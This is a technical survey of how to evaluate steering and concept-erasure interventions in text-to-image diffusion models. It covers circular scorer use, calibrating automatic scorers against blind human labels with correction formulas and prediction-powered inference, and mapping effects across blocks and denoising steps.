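Xu and colleagues' steering benchmark, published in September 2026, separates the target region from the rest of the picture. It has 1,000 cases, ten for each of 100 target concepts, divided equally among colour, material, texture or pattern, local appearance, and local state or geometry. The method adds a single SAE feature at every denoising step, only inside the mask.

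To score the target, they crop both pictures to the box around the object, enlarged by 15% on each side, and compare the crops with a description q such as "red dress":

gain = S(crop of steered image, q) − S(crop of unsteered image, q)

where S is the cosine similarity from SigLIP 2. The side effect is the masked LPIPS defined earlier. Both are in thousandths below.

| | SANA-Sprint, gain | SANA-Sprint, outside change | Nitro, gain | Nitro, outside change | SANA, gain | SANA, outside change |
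|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten prompt | 37.9 | 392.8 | 36.4 | 289.6 | 39.3 | 421.1 |
| Dense direction | 38.8 | 147.4 | 29.0 | 59.5 | 34.8 | 219.2 |
| Best single feature | 33.4 | 165.6 | 22.6 | 54–55 | 30.0 | 242.0 |

The dense direction is computed by generating the picture twice from the same noise, once with the original prompt and once with a prompt for the edited scene, and taking the difference between the average activations in the target region. Because it uses a generation of the edited scene, it is a demanding reference for a method that is given only a text query.

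On SANA-Sprint, a one-step generator, the rewritten prompt and the dense direction have almost the same gain on the target (37.9 and 38.8), but the rewritten prompt changed the rest of the picture 2.7 times as much. Measuring only the target would miss this difference. Part of it comes from where each intervention acts. A new prompt affects every region of the image, while the dense direction is added only inside the masked region, and its effects spread as later layers exchange information between regions. Adding the dense direction everywhere, or applying the new prompt only inside the mask, would separate the benefit of the direction from that of the mask.

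The outside change is larger in SANA, the multi-step model that SANA-Sprint is based on, than in SANA-Sprint. This could be because the edit can spread further with each denoising step, but the two models also differ in other ways.

Xu and colleagues emphasise that a single feature reaches up to 86% of the dense direction's gain, but single features compare less well once outside change is also considered. They tested 15 SAEs with two ways of choosing the feature, which gives 30 results on SANA-Sprint. All 30 have a smaller gain than the dense direction, and none has a smaller outside change. On Nitro, the best features gain less than the dense direction but also disturb the background slightly less. A single point for each method can't show which is better there, though a trade-off curve could.

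### One scorer in three roles

This benchmark uses SigLIP 2 to choose the feature and the strength and to score the result, so the general worry about circular scoring applies at every stage.

The method represents each feature by the average SigLIP 2 embedding of the 64 image patches that activate it most, weighted by activation. It then picks the feature whose average is closest to the embedding of the query. "Direct" retrieval uses the whole query, such as "red dress", and can select a feature for dresses. "Contrastive" retrieval subtracts the embedding of "dress" from that of "red dress" and searches with the difference. The method then tries ten strengths and keeps the one with the highest SigLIP 2 gain for each picture.

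Contrastive retrieval had the higher average gain in all 45 comparisons, and on SANA-Sprint it raised the average from 21.8 to 30.6. Much of this gain is probably real, since looking for features related to redness is a sensible way to make a dress red. But if SigLIP 2 associates some irrelevant texture with the word "red", contrastive retrieval will tend to find features for that texture, and SigLIP 2 will also score the resulting images higher. Rescoring the finished images with a model from another family would show how much of the gain remains.

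The comparison with the dense direction is more reliable. SigLIP 2 was used to choose the strength for both, but it was used to choose the direction only for the single features. Any circularity should therefore favour the single features, yet they scored lower.

Every SAE has a gain above zero, the lowest being 13.8, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the strength is chosen separately for each picture. The results table has a row for no intervention, where the gain is zero by definition, but no row for random features given the same ten attempts. Such a row would show how much of the 13.8 comes from choosing the best strength for each picture.

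Choosing the strength by gain alone also affects the reported background change. If one strength scores 0.0301 and double that strength scores 0.0302, the rule selects the stronger one, even if it changes the background twice as much. Background change matters only when two gains are exactly equal. The reported background change is therefore the change at the strength with the highest SigLIP 2 gain, and a lower strength might have changed the background less while keeping nearly all of the gain.

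This makes the effect of retrieval on the background hard to interpret. Compared with direct retrieval, contrastive retrieval reduced the outside change for 14 of 15 SAEs on Nitro and increased it for all 15 on SANA. The contrastive features may spread differently in the two models, or the rule may have led to different strengths for them.

A fairer rule first sets a limit on outside change, such as a masked LPIPS of 0.1, and then compares the average gain each method achieves within that limit. Repeating this for several limits gives the trade-off curve. The sweep already includes an image at each of the ten strengths, so a first version of the curve requires no new images.

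## Checking the scorer against human labels

An intervention changes the images a model generates, and a scorer that was accurate on the original images can be badly wrong on the new ones. Researchers can check whether the scorer is still accurate by having people label a sample of the new images and comparing their labels with the scorer's.

### A style classifier that failed on newer generators

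While preparing their style-removal test, Xu and colleagues tried the classifier released with *UnlearnCanvas* on unedited images from two newer generators. It classified the style correctly for only 9.9% of images from SANA-Sprint and 9.5% from Nitro-1-PixArt. Both generators would therefore have had an unlearning accuracy of about 90% before any style was removed.

They then trained a new classifier for each generator, using that generator's own images of 50 styles and some plain images. The table gives the accuracy of each classifier on the same external test sets, which had 1,224 images per generator:

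| Classifier | SANA-Sprint images | Nitro images |
|---|---|---|
| Released with *UnlearnCanvas* | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Trained on the other generator | 51.1% | 52.6% |
| Trained on the same generator | 77.5% | 66.7% |

Even the new classifiers were less accurate on the other generator's images than on their own, by about 25 points for the SANA-Sprint classifier and 16 for the Nitro one. An accuracy of 66.7% means that a third of Nitro's images would still have counted as successful removals with no intervention.

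Xu and colleagues therefore kept only the styles that the new classifiers recognised at least 80% of the time, on both validation and external images, for both generators. Ten of the 50 styles passed. They fixed the list using unedited images, before seeing any intervention results, so they couldn't favour styles that their method removed well. On the unedited images in the main experiment, the classifiers recognised each of the ten at least 90% of the time. However, the results cover only styles that a classifier can easily recognise, and other styles may be harder or easier to remove.

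This check seems to treat the style named in the prompt as the correct label, so if Nitro draws a poor ukiyo-e print, the generator's mistake counts as a classifier error. The check also covers only unedited images. Some images counted as successful removals still showed traces of the style, which suggests that the classifier missed more of it after the intervention than before.

### Labelling the images blind

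Human labels can close both gaps if people label what an image shows, not what its prompt requested. Xu and colleagues did this in a separate experiment on detecting nudity. In one test set of 80 images, 40 came from prompts that asked for nudity. People found nudity in 35 images and were uncertain about two, so at least three of those 40 did not contain it.

For an intervention meant to remove dogs, the check could go like this:

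1. Draw a random sample of images from each condition, including the failures.
2. Shuffle the two samples together, remove file names and anything else that reveals the condition, and show the images one at a time.
3. Ask a precise question, give examples of borderline cases, and allow the answer "can't tell".
4. Have at least three people label every image independently, without seeing the scorer's answer.
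5. Measure how often they agree, and take the majority answer as the label.
6. Compare the labels with the scorer's answers, separately for each condition.

The comparison gives two rates. Sensitivity is the share of images with a dog in which the scorer reports one. The false-positive rate is the share of images without a dog in which the scorer reports one anyway. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute because a scorer that never reports a dog is still 80% accurate if only 20% of the edited images contain one.

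If the intervention leaves visible damage, people may guess which images it produced, even if the researcher shuffles them carefully. Asking about damage separately should help, because people who can report poor quality in its own question are less likely to answer "no dog" when the dog is badly drawn. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), annotators answered two yes/no questions about each image, one on whether it matched the prompt and one on whether the objects were well formed.

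It also helps to include images likely to fool the scorer. Xu and colleagues added 40 such images to their nudity test, showing things like swimwear, sports clothing and bare limbs. For a scorer that detects dogs, the images might show wolves, foxes and soft toys. The researcher should report results on these images separately, because they are more common in the test than in ordinary output and would otherwise inflate the false-positive rate.

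### Correcting the observed rate

Once the two error rates are known, the researcher can work backwards from the scorer's count to the true rate. The earlier discussion of detectors gave the observed rate as r = a·q + b·(1 − q), where q is the true rate, a the sensitivity and b the false-positive rate. Collecting the terms in q gives r − b = q·(a − b), and so

q = (r − b) / (a − b)

or, in words, true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

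Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 finds dogs in 73% of images before an intervention and 22% after it. The true rates are (0.73 − 0.05)/0.85 = 80% and (0.22 − 0.05)/0.85 = 20%. The true drop is therefore 60 points, not the observed 51.

Now suppose that the intervention also degrades the images, and the detector's sensitivity falls to 0.50 afterwards. The second true rate becomes (0.22 − 0.05)/0.45, or about 38%:

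| | Before | After | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 73% | 22% | 51 points |
| Corrected with sensitivity 0.90 in both conditions | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Corrected with sensitivity 0.50 after the intervention | 80% | 38% | 42 points |

The observed drop now overstates the true drop of 42 points. A researcher who measured the error rates only on unedited images and applied them to both conditions would report a drop of 60 points, which is even less accurate than the observed drop. This is the main reason to label images from both conditions.

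The formula can also give impossible answers. If the detector finds dogs in 3% of images and its false-positive rate is 5%, the corrected rate is about −2%. This usually means the true rate is near zero and the estimates are slightly off, but it can also mean the false-positive rate was measured on a different kind of image.

### Small errors in accurate classifiers

In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) tested whether classifier errors matter even when the classifier is good. They had people label the apparent gender of about 9,000 faces from each of two GANs and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. For the GAN faces, people also labeled whether the hair was black. They then compared the proportions in these labels with those that classifiers reported.

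According to the human labels, 64.2% of the faces from StyleGAN2 were women. One classifier, which correctly labeled 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men, estimated the share at 61.0%. A weaker one, which correctly labeled 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, estimated it at 53.2%, which would have made an unbalanced generator look nearly balanced. The correction formula brought the two estimates to 63.8% and 63.6%.

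Errors were smaller for Stable Diffusion, where CLIP was the classifier. For the prompt "A photo with the face of an individual", CLIP classified 20.3% of the images as women, compared with 18.6% in the human labels and 18.7% after correction. CLIP's figure was off by 1.7 percentage points, which Teo and colleagues report as a 9.14% error because they divide the difference by the true share. Changing "one person" to "a person" in the prompt had a far larger effect, raising the true share of women from 22.6% to 54.8%.

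They argue that such errors cast doubt on earlier papers, which reported fairness improvements of 0.3% to 2.4%. The doubt is serious if the classifier's error rates differ between the generators being compared, or if a paper claims to reach an exact target such as equal shares. If the classifier makes the same errors on both generators, the errors only slightly shrink the measured difference between them.

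The balance measurements described earlier are used to make claims of the second kind. A classifier that is right about 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men would label exactly 50% of the images as women when the true share was 51.9%. That true share gives a fairness discrepancy of about 0.027, roughly ten times the scores of 0.002 and 0.003 that two methods achieved for gender. Ranking the two methods by those scores would make sense only with a nearly perfect classifier.

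Teo and colleagues took CLIP's error rates from real photographs of celebrities, then checked that these were close to its error rates on generated faces. The failure of the *UnlearnCanvas* classifier shows why the check on generated faces is necessary.

### Error rates that change with the generator

GenEval, a popular benchmark for text-to-image models, scores images with an object detector and CLIP. In the study that introduced it, *GenEval* (2023), the automatic score agreed with human annotators on 83% of images, not far below the 88% agreement between pairs of annotators. Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with eight generators and 23,226 human annotations:

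| Generator | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The images had changed while the scorer stayed the same. Its detector was trained on photographs that usually show a dining table from above, with chairs or people around it, so it can miss a correct picture of a table that doesn't look like this. Gemini beat Stable Diffusion 2.1 by 31 points on the automatic scores and by 51 points on the human scores. An intervention that changes lighting, viewpoint or style could cause the same kind of error without damaging the images.

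Saaro, von Däniken and colleagues (2026), in *Do NOT Classify and Count*, a paper from the EACL conference, measured error rates separately for each generator. Each prompt asked for between one and six animals of one kind, such as two sheep. They generated 10,000 images with each of three models, and two researchers labelled 100 images per model, first independently and then by discussion where they disagreed. Three automatic scorers judged whether each image contained the right number of animals. From the published counts, the error rates on two of the generators work out as follows:

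| Scorer | Stable Diffusion 3.5, sensitivity | Stable Diffusion 3.5, false positives | FLUX.1-dev, sensitivity | FLUX.1-dev, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 92% | 26% | 86% | 9% |
| DETR | 93% | 15% | 95% | 6% |
| LLaVA | 79% | 23% | 89% | 11% |

Every scorer approved more wrong images from Stable Diffusion than from FLUX, which can change which generator appears better. YOLOv8 approved about 61% of Stable Diffusion's images and 59% of FLUX's. Correcting each figure with YOLOv8's error rates on that generator's images gives 53% for Stable Diffusion and 65% for FLUX, which reverses the order. Using the error rates from Stable Diffusion's images for both gives 53% and 50%, which leaves Stable Diffusion ahead. FLUX leads 65 to 61 in the human labels, but 100 labels per generator are too few to settle which is better.

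Saaro and colleagues treat the true rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate as unknowns rather than using the formula directly. They give each a range of plausible values based on the human labels, then compute which combinations also fit the number of images the scorer approved. This gives a range for the true rate that includes the uncertainty about the scorer. They say that without this calibration, Stable Diffusion is almost certainly better than FLUX according to all three scorers. But in their own counts it is ahead only with YOLOv8, so this claim looks like a mistake. After calibration, the probability that Stable Diffusion is better ranges from 47% to 83% depending on the scorer, compared with 28% from the human labels alone, so the calibrated comparison doesn't settle which model is better either.

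The worst failure comes from a study of text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models judge two other models' answers to biology questions with known answers. One model was actually 4.8 points more accurate than the other, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3 points behind.

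Fiedler recommends reporting J, the sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, for each system being compared. J is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose answers carry no information. In the biology test, this judge's J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for the other, a clear warning against applying a shared correction to both. But similar values of J don't guarantee a good result. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction falsely showed a significant difference between them. Researchers who compare images with and without an intervention should therefore use separate error rates even if the two sets look alike.

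### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

Separate correction magnifies every error in the estimates because it divides by J. In the dog example, J is only 0.45 after the intervention, so errors more than double. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced an alternative method of the same name, which combines a small set of reliable measurements with a large set of machine predictions.

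The method uses the machine's average over many images and subtracts the machine's average error, which the researcher estimates from the images that people have labelled. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted it to paired comparisons between two translation systems, and the same formula works for an intervention:

Δ = λ·M + (H − λ·m)

M is the machine's average paired difference over a large set of pairs without human labels. H and m are the human and machine averages over a smaller set of pairs with both kinds of label. The weight λ controls how much the machine labels affect the estimate. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels.

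For example, suppose the machine finds a drop of 51 points over 1,000 unlabelled pairs. On another 100 pairs, people find a drop of 42 points and the machine finds 50. The machine overstated the drop by 8 points on those 100 pairs, so with λ = 1 the estimate is a drop of 51 − 8 = 43 points.

The scorer can be biased, or more accurate before the intervention than after it, without biasing this estimate, because the labelled pairs show the combined effect of all its errors. But the labelled and unlabelled examples must be random samples from the same population, and the scorer must not depend on the data in the analysis (*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, 2025). A researcher therefore can't label only the strange-looking pairs, or use the same labels to both train and correct the scorer. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) avoids the second restriction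 by training the scorer on some of the labels, measuring its errors on the rest, and rotating the labels until each has been used for both.

*PPI++* (2023) points out that if the scorer is poor, the original method can give wider intervals than the human labels alone. Choosing the scorer's weight, λ, from the data to minimise the variance fixes this, because a useless scorer then gets a weight near zero.

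The table shows approximate 95% intervals for the dog example, if the detector scores 1,000 images in each condition and people label another 100 in each:

| Method | Before (true rate 80%) | After (true rate 38%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±7.3 points | ±16.4 points |
| Human labels alone | ±7.8 points | ±9.5 points |
| Prediction-powered, best λ | ±5.4 points | ±8.2 points |

After the intervention, the correction formula does much worse than ignoring the detector. It uses the human labels only to estimate the detector's error rates and discards their direct count of how many of the 100 images contain a dog. With few labels and a poor scorer, prediction-powered inference is better. The correction formula is still useful for working out how much a known change in sensitivity could matter.

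### What a machine label is worth

Gao and colleagues show that, with plenty of unlabelled pairs, machine scoring reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between the human and machine differences. With a correlation of 0.5, the reduction is 25%, so 100 labelled pairs are as informative as about 133 without machine scoring. With a correlation of 0.9, the reduction is 81%, and 100 labelled pairs are as informative as about 526. Scoring more images can't raise the reduction above the squared correlation.

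The important correlation is between the difference in the scorer's scores within each pair and the difference in the human labels. A scorer could rank images well across different prompts and still miss the change that an intervention makes within a pair. This correlation is worth computing on the first few dozen labelled pairs, since it shows whether the scorer is worth using.

Saaro and colleagues' results for images show that automatic labels can't be treated as independent observations of the truth. Nearly 10,000 labels from DETR, their best scorer, added as much information as 111 more human labels for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 270 more for FLUX. LLaVA's labels added as much as 39 more human labels for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 117 more for FLUX. On the third generator, Stable Cascade, LLaVA approved none of the images, although people approved five out of 100, and including its labels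 made the estimate less certain than using the human labels alone. The tasks were simple and the scorers fairly weak by current standards, so better scorers should add more information.

### When people disagree or make mistakes

People agree much more on simple questions than on vague ones. When Kamath and colleagues asked whether an image matched its prompt, all three annotators gave the same answer in 85.1% of cases. For *KnowVis* (2026), three trained annotators who had passed a qualifying test rated quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction on five-point scales. They were unanimous in 57% of cases, and in 13% their ratings differed by two points or more. An intervention that shifts the average rating by 0.2 will be hard to detect with labels like these, whereas a question like "Is there a dog in the picture?" requires far fewer labels.

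The usual measures of agreement correct for chance and can mislead when one answer is rare. Suppose two people check 100 images after an intervention has removed nearly all the dogs. They agree that 95 images have no dog and that one does, and each sees a dog in two images where the other doesn't. They agree on 96% of the images, but Cohen's kappa is only 0.31, because two people who nearly always answer "no" would agree on 94% by chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.96 for the same answers. *TerraVis* (2026) uses AC1 for yes/no labels on whether an image contains anything inconsistent with the real world, and reports 0.60 and 0.56 on two sets of prompts. Agreement there is only moderate because the question itself is hard to judge. Reporting the raw agreement and the number of "yes" answers alongside either measure avoids most of the confusion.

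Mistakes in the labels also distort the scorer's measured error rates. If three people each mislabelled 5% of images independently, they would all agree on about 85% of images, so 5% is a plausible error rate for a simple question. *UniGenBench++* (2025) similarly reports that single annotators matched the consensus of the others in 94.8% of judgements.

Suppose that a detector is perfect and one person with a 5% error rate labels the images. If 80% of the images contain a dog, the detector's sensitivity appears to be 99%. If an intervention reduces the true rate to 20%, its sensitivity appears to be only 83%, because many of the images labelled "dog" are now human mistakes. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the intervention had made the detector worse. Using the majority vote of three such people would raise the 83% to 97%.

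A majority vote helps less if people make the same mistakes, as they might with a small dog in a dark corner. It's therefore sensible to recheck every image where the scorer and the majority disagree, preferably with a new person who doesn't know which answer came from the scorer. Rechecking only these images tends to favour the scorer, because it misses the mistakes that the scorer and the majority share. The researcher should therefore also recheck a random sample of the images where they agree.

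Researchers need to treat "can't tell" answers with similar care. Xu and colleagues left out the five of their 200 images that people marked as uncertain, which makes little difference with so few. But if an intervention produces many half-formed dogs, leaving them out could remove most of the measured effect. The share of uncertain images in each condition is then a result too. The researcher can also compute the effect twice, once counting all the uncertain images as dogs and once counting none of them.

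### How many labels to collect

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on how many of the labelled images are true cases. If 20% of the edited images contain a dog, 100 labels will include about 20 dogs, and an estimated sensitivity of 90% could be off by 13 percentage points either way. A researcher who mainly wants the true rate can label a random sample of the images that the scorer flagged and another of those it didn't, then average the share of dogs in the two groups, weighted by group size. This is especially useful when the scorer flags only a few per cent of the images, since an ordinary random sample would include very few flagged images.

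The reliability of human labels also depends on the number of annotators and prompts. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) found that reliability levelled off at four to five annotators, and that 20 prompts per skill were too few for stable estimates while 30 were enough. Those figures come from comparing ways of collecting labels, and measuring a small effect will usually take more prompts.

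Human labels for a simple question cost little. If three people label 200 images from each of two conditions and take ten seconds per image, the work takes three hours and 20 minutes, or $50 at $15 an hour. Detailed ratings take longer and require more training. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) surveyed earlier papers and found problems with both the reliability of human evaluations and how openly researchers described them. Readers need to know the exact question, the number of labelers, how the researcher chose the images, and how much the labelers agreed before any discussion. Publishing the labels with the images lets other researchers test newer scorers without paying for labeling again.

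## Finding where and when an intervention works

If a model has 57 blocks and runs for 50 steps, a researcher could add the same direction at any of 2,850 combinations of block and step. The direction may work at some combinations, ruin the image at others and have no effect at the rest. Researchers can use a scorer that has passed its checks to search for the combinations that work.

### Mapping the effect

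A map extends the sweep of strengths to blocks and denoising steps. Each cell in the map is one combination of blocks, steps and strength, and every cell uses the same prompts and noise. Three groups of blocks, three groups of steps and five strengths make 45 cells, so 100 prompts require 4,500 edited images and 100 unedited ones. Strength should again be a fraction of the typical activation at each block and step.

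Suppose that a researcher has a direction for adding hats. At one strength, the map might look like this, with the change in the occurrence rate of hats in percentage points, followed by the LPIPS outside the head:

| | Early steps | Middle steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First blocks | +3, 0.42 | +2, 0.12 | 0, 0.02 |
| Middle blocks | +22, 0.45 | +24, 0.15 | +1, 0.03 |
| Last blocks | +6, 0.20 | +5, 0.08 | 0, 0.05 |

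The direction works best in the middle blocks. Applying it there at early or middle steps adds about the same number of hats, but applying it at early steps changes the rest of the picture three times as much, so the middle steps are the better choice. If each change has a 95% interval of about ±8 points, the small effects in the other blocks could all be noise. The maps for the other four strengths would show whether a higher strength helps.

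As with any sweep, the final result should come from prompts that weren't used in the sweep. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026) tries to bring erased concepts back. It chooses its intervention strength on validation cases and reports how often the concept returns on separate test cases.

A map also needs a score for the intended change. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, present a toolkit that runs such sweeps and plots success against strength and location. In one demonstration, they trained a small edit in different regions of SDXL Turbo's U-Net to add spectacles to the subject. They judged from the pictures that the edit worked best in the up blocks for "A photo of Jack Sparrow" and in the down blocks for Simba. But the CLIP score for Jack Sparrow was lowest in the up blocks, at 0.246 compared with 0.321 for the unedited image, because it compared each picture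 with a prompt that doesn't mention spectacles. Choosing the region with the highest score would therefore have ruled out the best region for Jack Sparrow.

The demonstration also suggests that the best region can depend on the prompt. If so, a map averaged over many prompts could hide two different patterns. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers at selected layers and steps, adjusts the steering strength for each prompt. It doesn't steer prompts unrelated to the concept, and it caps the strength for closely related ones to avoid damaging the image.

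### Why an effect doesn't show where a concept is stored

A large effect in one cell shows that changing the activations there changes the picture, but not that the model stores the concept there. The block may only pass on information that other blocks supply and use. Similarly, cutting the cable between a radio studio and its transmitter stops the broadcast, though the cable only carries the programme.

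A cell with no effect is also hard to interpret. Later blocks may undo the change, or a U-Net's skip connections may carry the information around the changed block. If two blocks both carry a concept, switching off only one may change nothing. The direction may also be wrong for that block, since a direction learned from one layer's activations may not mean anything in another. Researchers often learn a new direction for each cell to avoid this, but differences between cells then reflect the quality of the directions as well as the locations.

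### Layout early, style later

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) tested when an intervention can change layout and when it can change style. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 denoising steps, intervened at the U-Net's bottleneck, and trained separate SAEs for the start, middle and end of denoising.

To test layout, they tried to confine an object to one quarter of the picture by adding its features there and subtracting them everywhere else. A segmentation model then located the object's centre. They tested ten objects in each of the four quarters, so the success rate expected by chance is 25%.

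The style test used 1,000 prompts and added a feature for a cartoon look, a beach scene or a painting across the whole image. An edit succeeded if it raised the image's CLIP similarity to words describing the feature.

| Steps | Layout success | Style success | Change in CLIP similarity | LPIPS, style edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
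| Late | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

(The paper's prose swaps the early and late style results. The figures here follow its table.)

The 80% success rate is good evidence that an early intervention can move objects. The low rates for later steps are weaker evidence that the layout has become fixed, because Tinaz and colleagues used a strength of 4,000 in the early steps, 400 in the middle steps and 1,000 in the late steps. The rate for the middle steps may have been 35% partly because the intervention was ten times weaker than in the early steps. The middle-stage images already show distortions, so a much stronger intervention might simply have ruined them, but only testing a range of strengths would settle the question.

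The style success rates count any increase in similarity as a success, so random changes to the pictures would succeed about half the time. The 78% success rate for late steps is therefore compatible with the claim that late steps barely affect style, especially since the average increase in similarity was less than a third of that in the middle steps. The choice of features also favoured the middle steps, because the researchers picked features at the midpoint, partly by looking at the images that activated them most, and then used the features with the most similar word labels at the other two stages.

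Several of the paper's best-known conclusions are supported mainly by displayed images, including the claims that early style edits rearrange the composition, middle ones preserve it, and late ones change only fine texture. The check that this pattern holds across a range of strengths also relies on displayed images. The LPIPS values are consistent with these claims, but LPIPS can't separate a new layout from new textures, and 0.385 is not a small change. Comparing object masks before and after the edit would test the claims about composition, and comparing power spectra would test the claim about late texture. The texture claim seems likely to hold up, since other work found that high frequencies often change most late in denoising.

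Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, found a similar dependence on timing in FLUX Schnell, which they ran for four steps. Suppressing text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, but suppressing them during the last two steps removed it from none of 36. The suppression strength was the same in both conditions, and annotators labelled the images without knowing the condition, so this is cleaner evidence that timing matters.

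### Which blocks need the prompt

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) mapped concepts across the blocks of PixArt-α (28 blocks), FLUX (57) and SANA (10). For a prompt such as "the Batman inside a snow globe", they measured how strongly "the Batman" influenced the image through attention in each block. They averaged this over prompts and seeds and ranked the blocks by the average. Then they generated the image again, giving the top-ranked blocks the neutral prompt "a character inside a snow globe" and the other blocks the original prompt.

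The test covered artistic styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. CLIP measured each image's similarity to the concept, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, classified whether the concept was in the picture. Both were considered less reliable for styles, so the test used CSD, a model built to compare them.

In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four blocks was enough to remove the recognisable style of about 80% of the artists, but removing Van Gogh's style took about 12 blocks. In FLUX, changing only two blocks noticeably lowered the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, while information about animals was spread more widely across the model.

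The plots of CLIP scores include two useful reference lines, one for images with no intervention and one for images in which every block received the neutral prompt. These show how much of the possible change each set of blocks achieves. Zarei and colleagues also compared their ranking with a brute-force search of PixArt-α, which tried all 28 windows of six adjacent blocks, counting windows that wrap around from the last block to the first:

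| Six blocks chosen by | Fall in CLIP score | Fall in CSD score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention ranking | 0.0194 | 0.0700 |
| Best window in the search | 0.0232 | 0.0812 |

The ranking achieved about 85% of the best window's effect and was about 28 times faster than the brute-force search. However, the comparison didn't include six random blocks, so it doesn't show how much any six blocks would have achieved. The average effect of the windows in the brute-force search would provide most of the answer. If the average window lowered the CLIP score by 0.018, the ranking would add very little, whereas an average of 0.005 would make it impressive.

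This intervention tests where the model depends on the prompt, which is a narrower question than where it stores knowledge. One block may take in information from the word "Batman" while others use it to produce the cape and mask. The paper's fine-tuning results are stronger practical evidence. Training only five selected blocks of PixArt-α to erase an artist's style worked about as well as training the whole model and did less damage to other styles. But training any five blocks changes less of the model than training all 28, so this result also needs a comparison with randomly chosen blocks.

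### Fixing a colour without destroying the object

FLUX Schnell tends to draw a red stop sign even when the prompt asks for a white one. Mazur and colleagues used transcoders to look for the features responsible. Transcoders are small networks like SAEs, but they predict a layer's output from its input. The researchers then built attribution graphs, which estimate how much each earlier feature raises or lowers a chosen later one. For a feature that is active on red regions, the graph included features that link words such as "stop sign" with red.

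They compared ways of choosing which features to suppress, with a matched budget of four. Every set contained the same red feature and three companions from the text side of the model. Eight prompts with 30 seeds each gave 240 images per condition. One annotator labelled each image without knowing the condition:

| Choice of companions | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
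| No intervention | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| Red feature alone | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
| Largest contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| Most often active with the red feature | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

The contrast method left only 0.8% of objects red, but it destroyed three quarters of the objects. A researcher who counted only red objects would pick this method, but one who also used the label "object destroyed" would see the failure.

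The graph produced the requested colour 5.4 points more often than co-activation (the fifth row), but the difference was not significant. Mazur and colleagues put more weight on the graph's lower rate of destroyed objects, but this evidence is also fragile. The gap is 7.9 points, or 19 images. Thirty of the graph's 33 failures came from one prompt, "a blue strawberry on a white plate", for which its features destroyed the strawberry in every image. With only eight prompts, adding or removing one like this could easily change the ranking. When a vision-language model relabelled the images, the gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

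The advantage also appeared on two other models, which makes it more convincing. Among images where the unedited model showed the unwanted colour, edits using the graph's features fixed it in 81.9% on FLUX Dev, compared with 62.7% for co-activation, and in 65.7% on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with 41.4%. They also destroyed far fewer objects on both models. The same vision-language model did all the labelling, so people still need to check these results.

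Each method changed the same number of features, but not by the same amount. Every intervention multiplied a feature's activation by −80, which changes a very active feature more than a weak one. But the size of the change probably doesn't explain the ranking on its own, because the companion features chosen for high activation did almost no damage. Testing each method at several strengths would show whether a weaker intervention on the co-activation set could fix the colour with less damage.

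The effect depended heavily on the intervention's strength in the one experiment that included a sweep. The intervention amplified a feature for "right" and reversed one for "left" to move a red object to the right of the picture. At strength 3, the composition stayed the same in 98.8% of images. At 10, the red object was in the right half in 85% of images. At 30, 59 of the 80 images had degraded beyond recognition, so a test at only 3 or only 30 would have missed the effect.

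### Good detectors can be poor controls

In Tinaz and colleagues' experiments, SAE features predicted where objects would appear in the finished picture, even during the first denoising step. The predictions were more accurate by the middle of the process and stayed accurate to the end. Layout interventions, however, worked in the early steps, when the predictions were least accurate, and did no better than chance in the late steps.

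By the last steps of generation, the picture already contains a dog in the left corner. Many features will reflect that, but changing them doesn't move the dog.

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether SAE features that detect an object can also be used to control it, by comparing two uses of the same features. The first, steering, multiplies the object's features by a negative number or subtracts their directions. The second uses the features only to find the image patches that contain the object, then replaces those patches' activations with activations from other patches of the same image.

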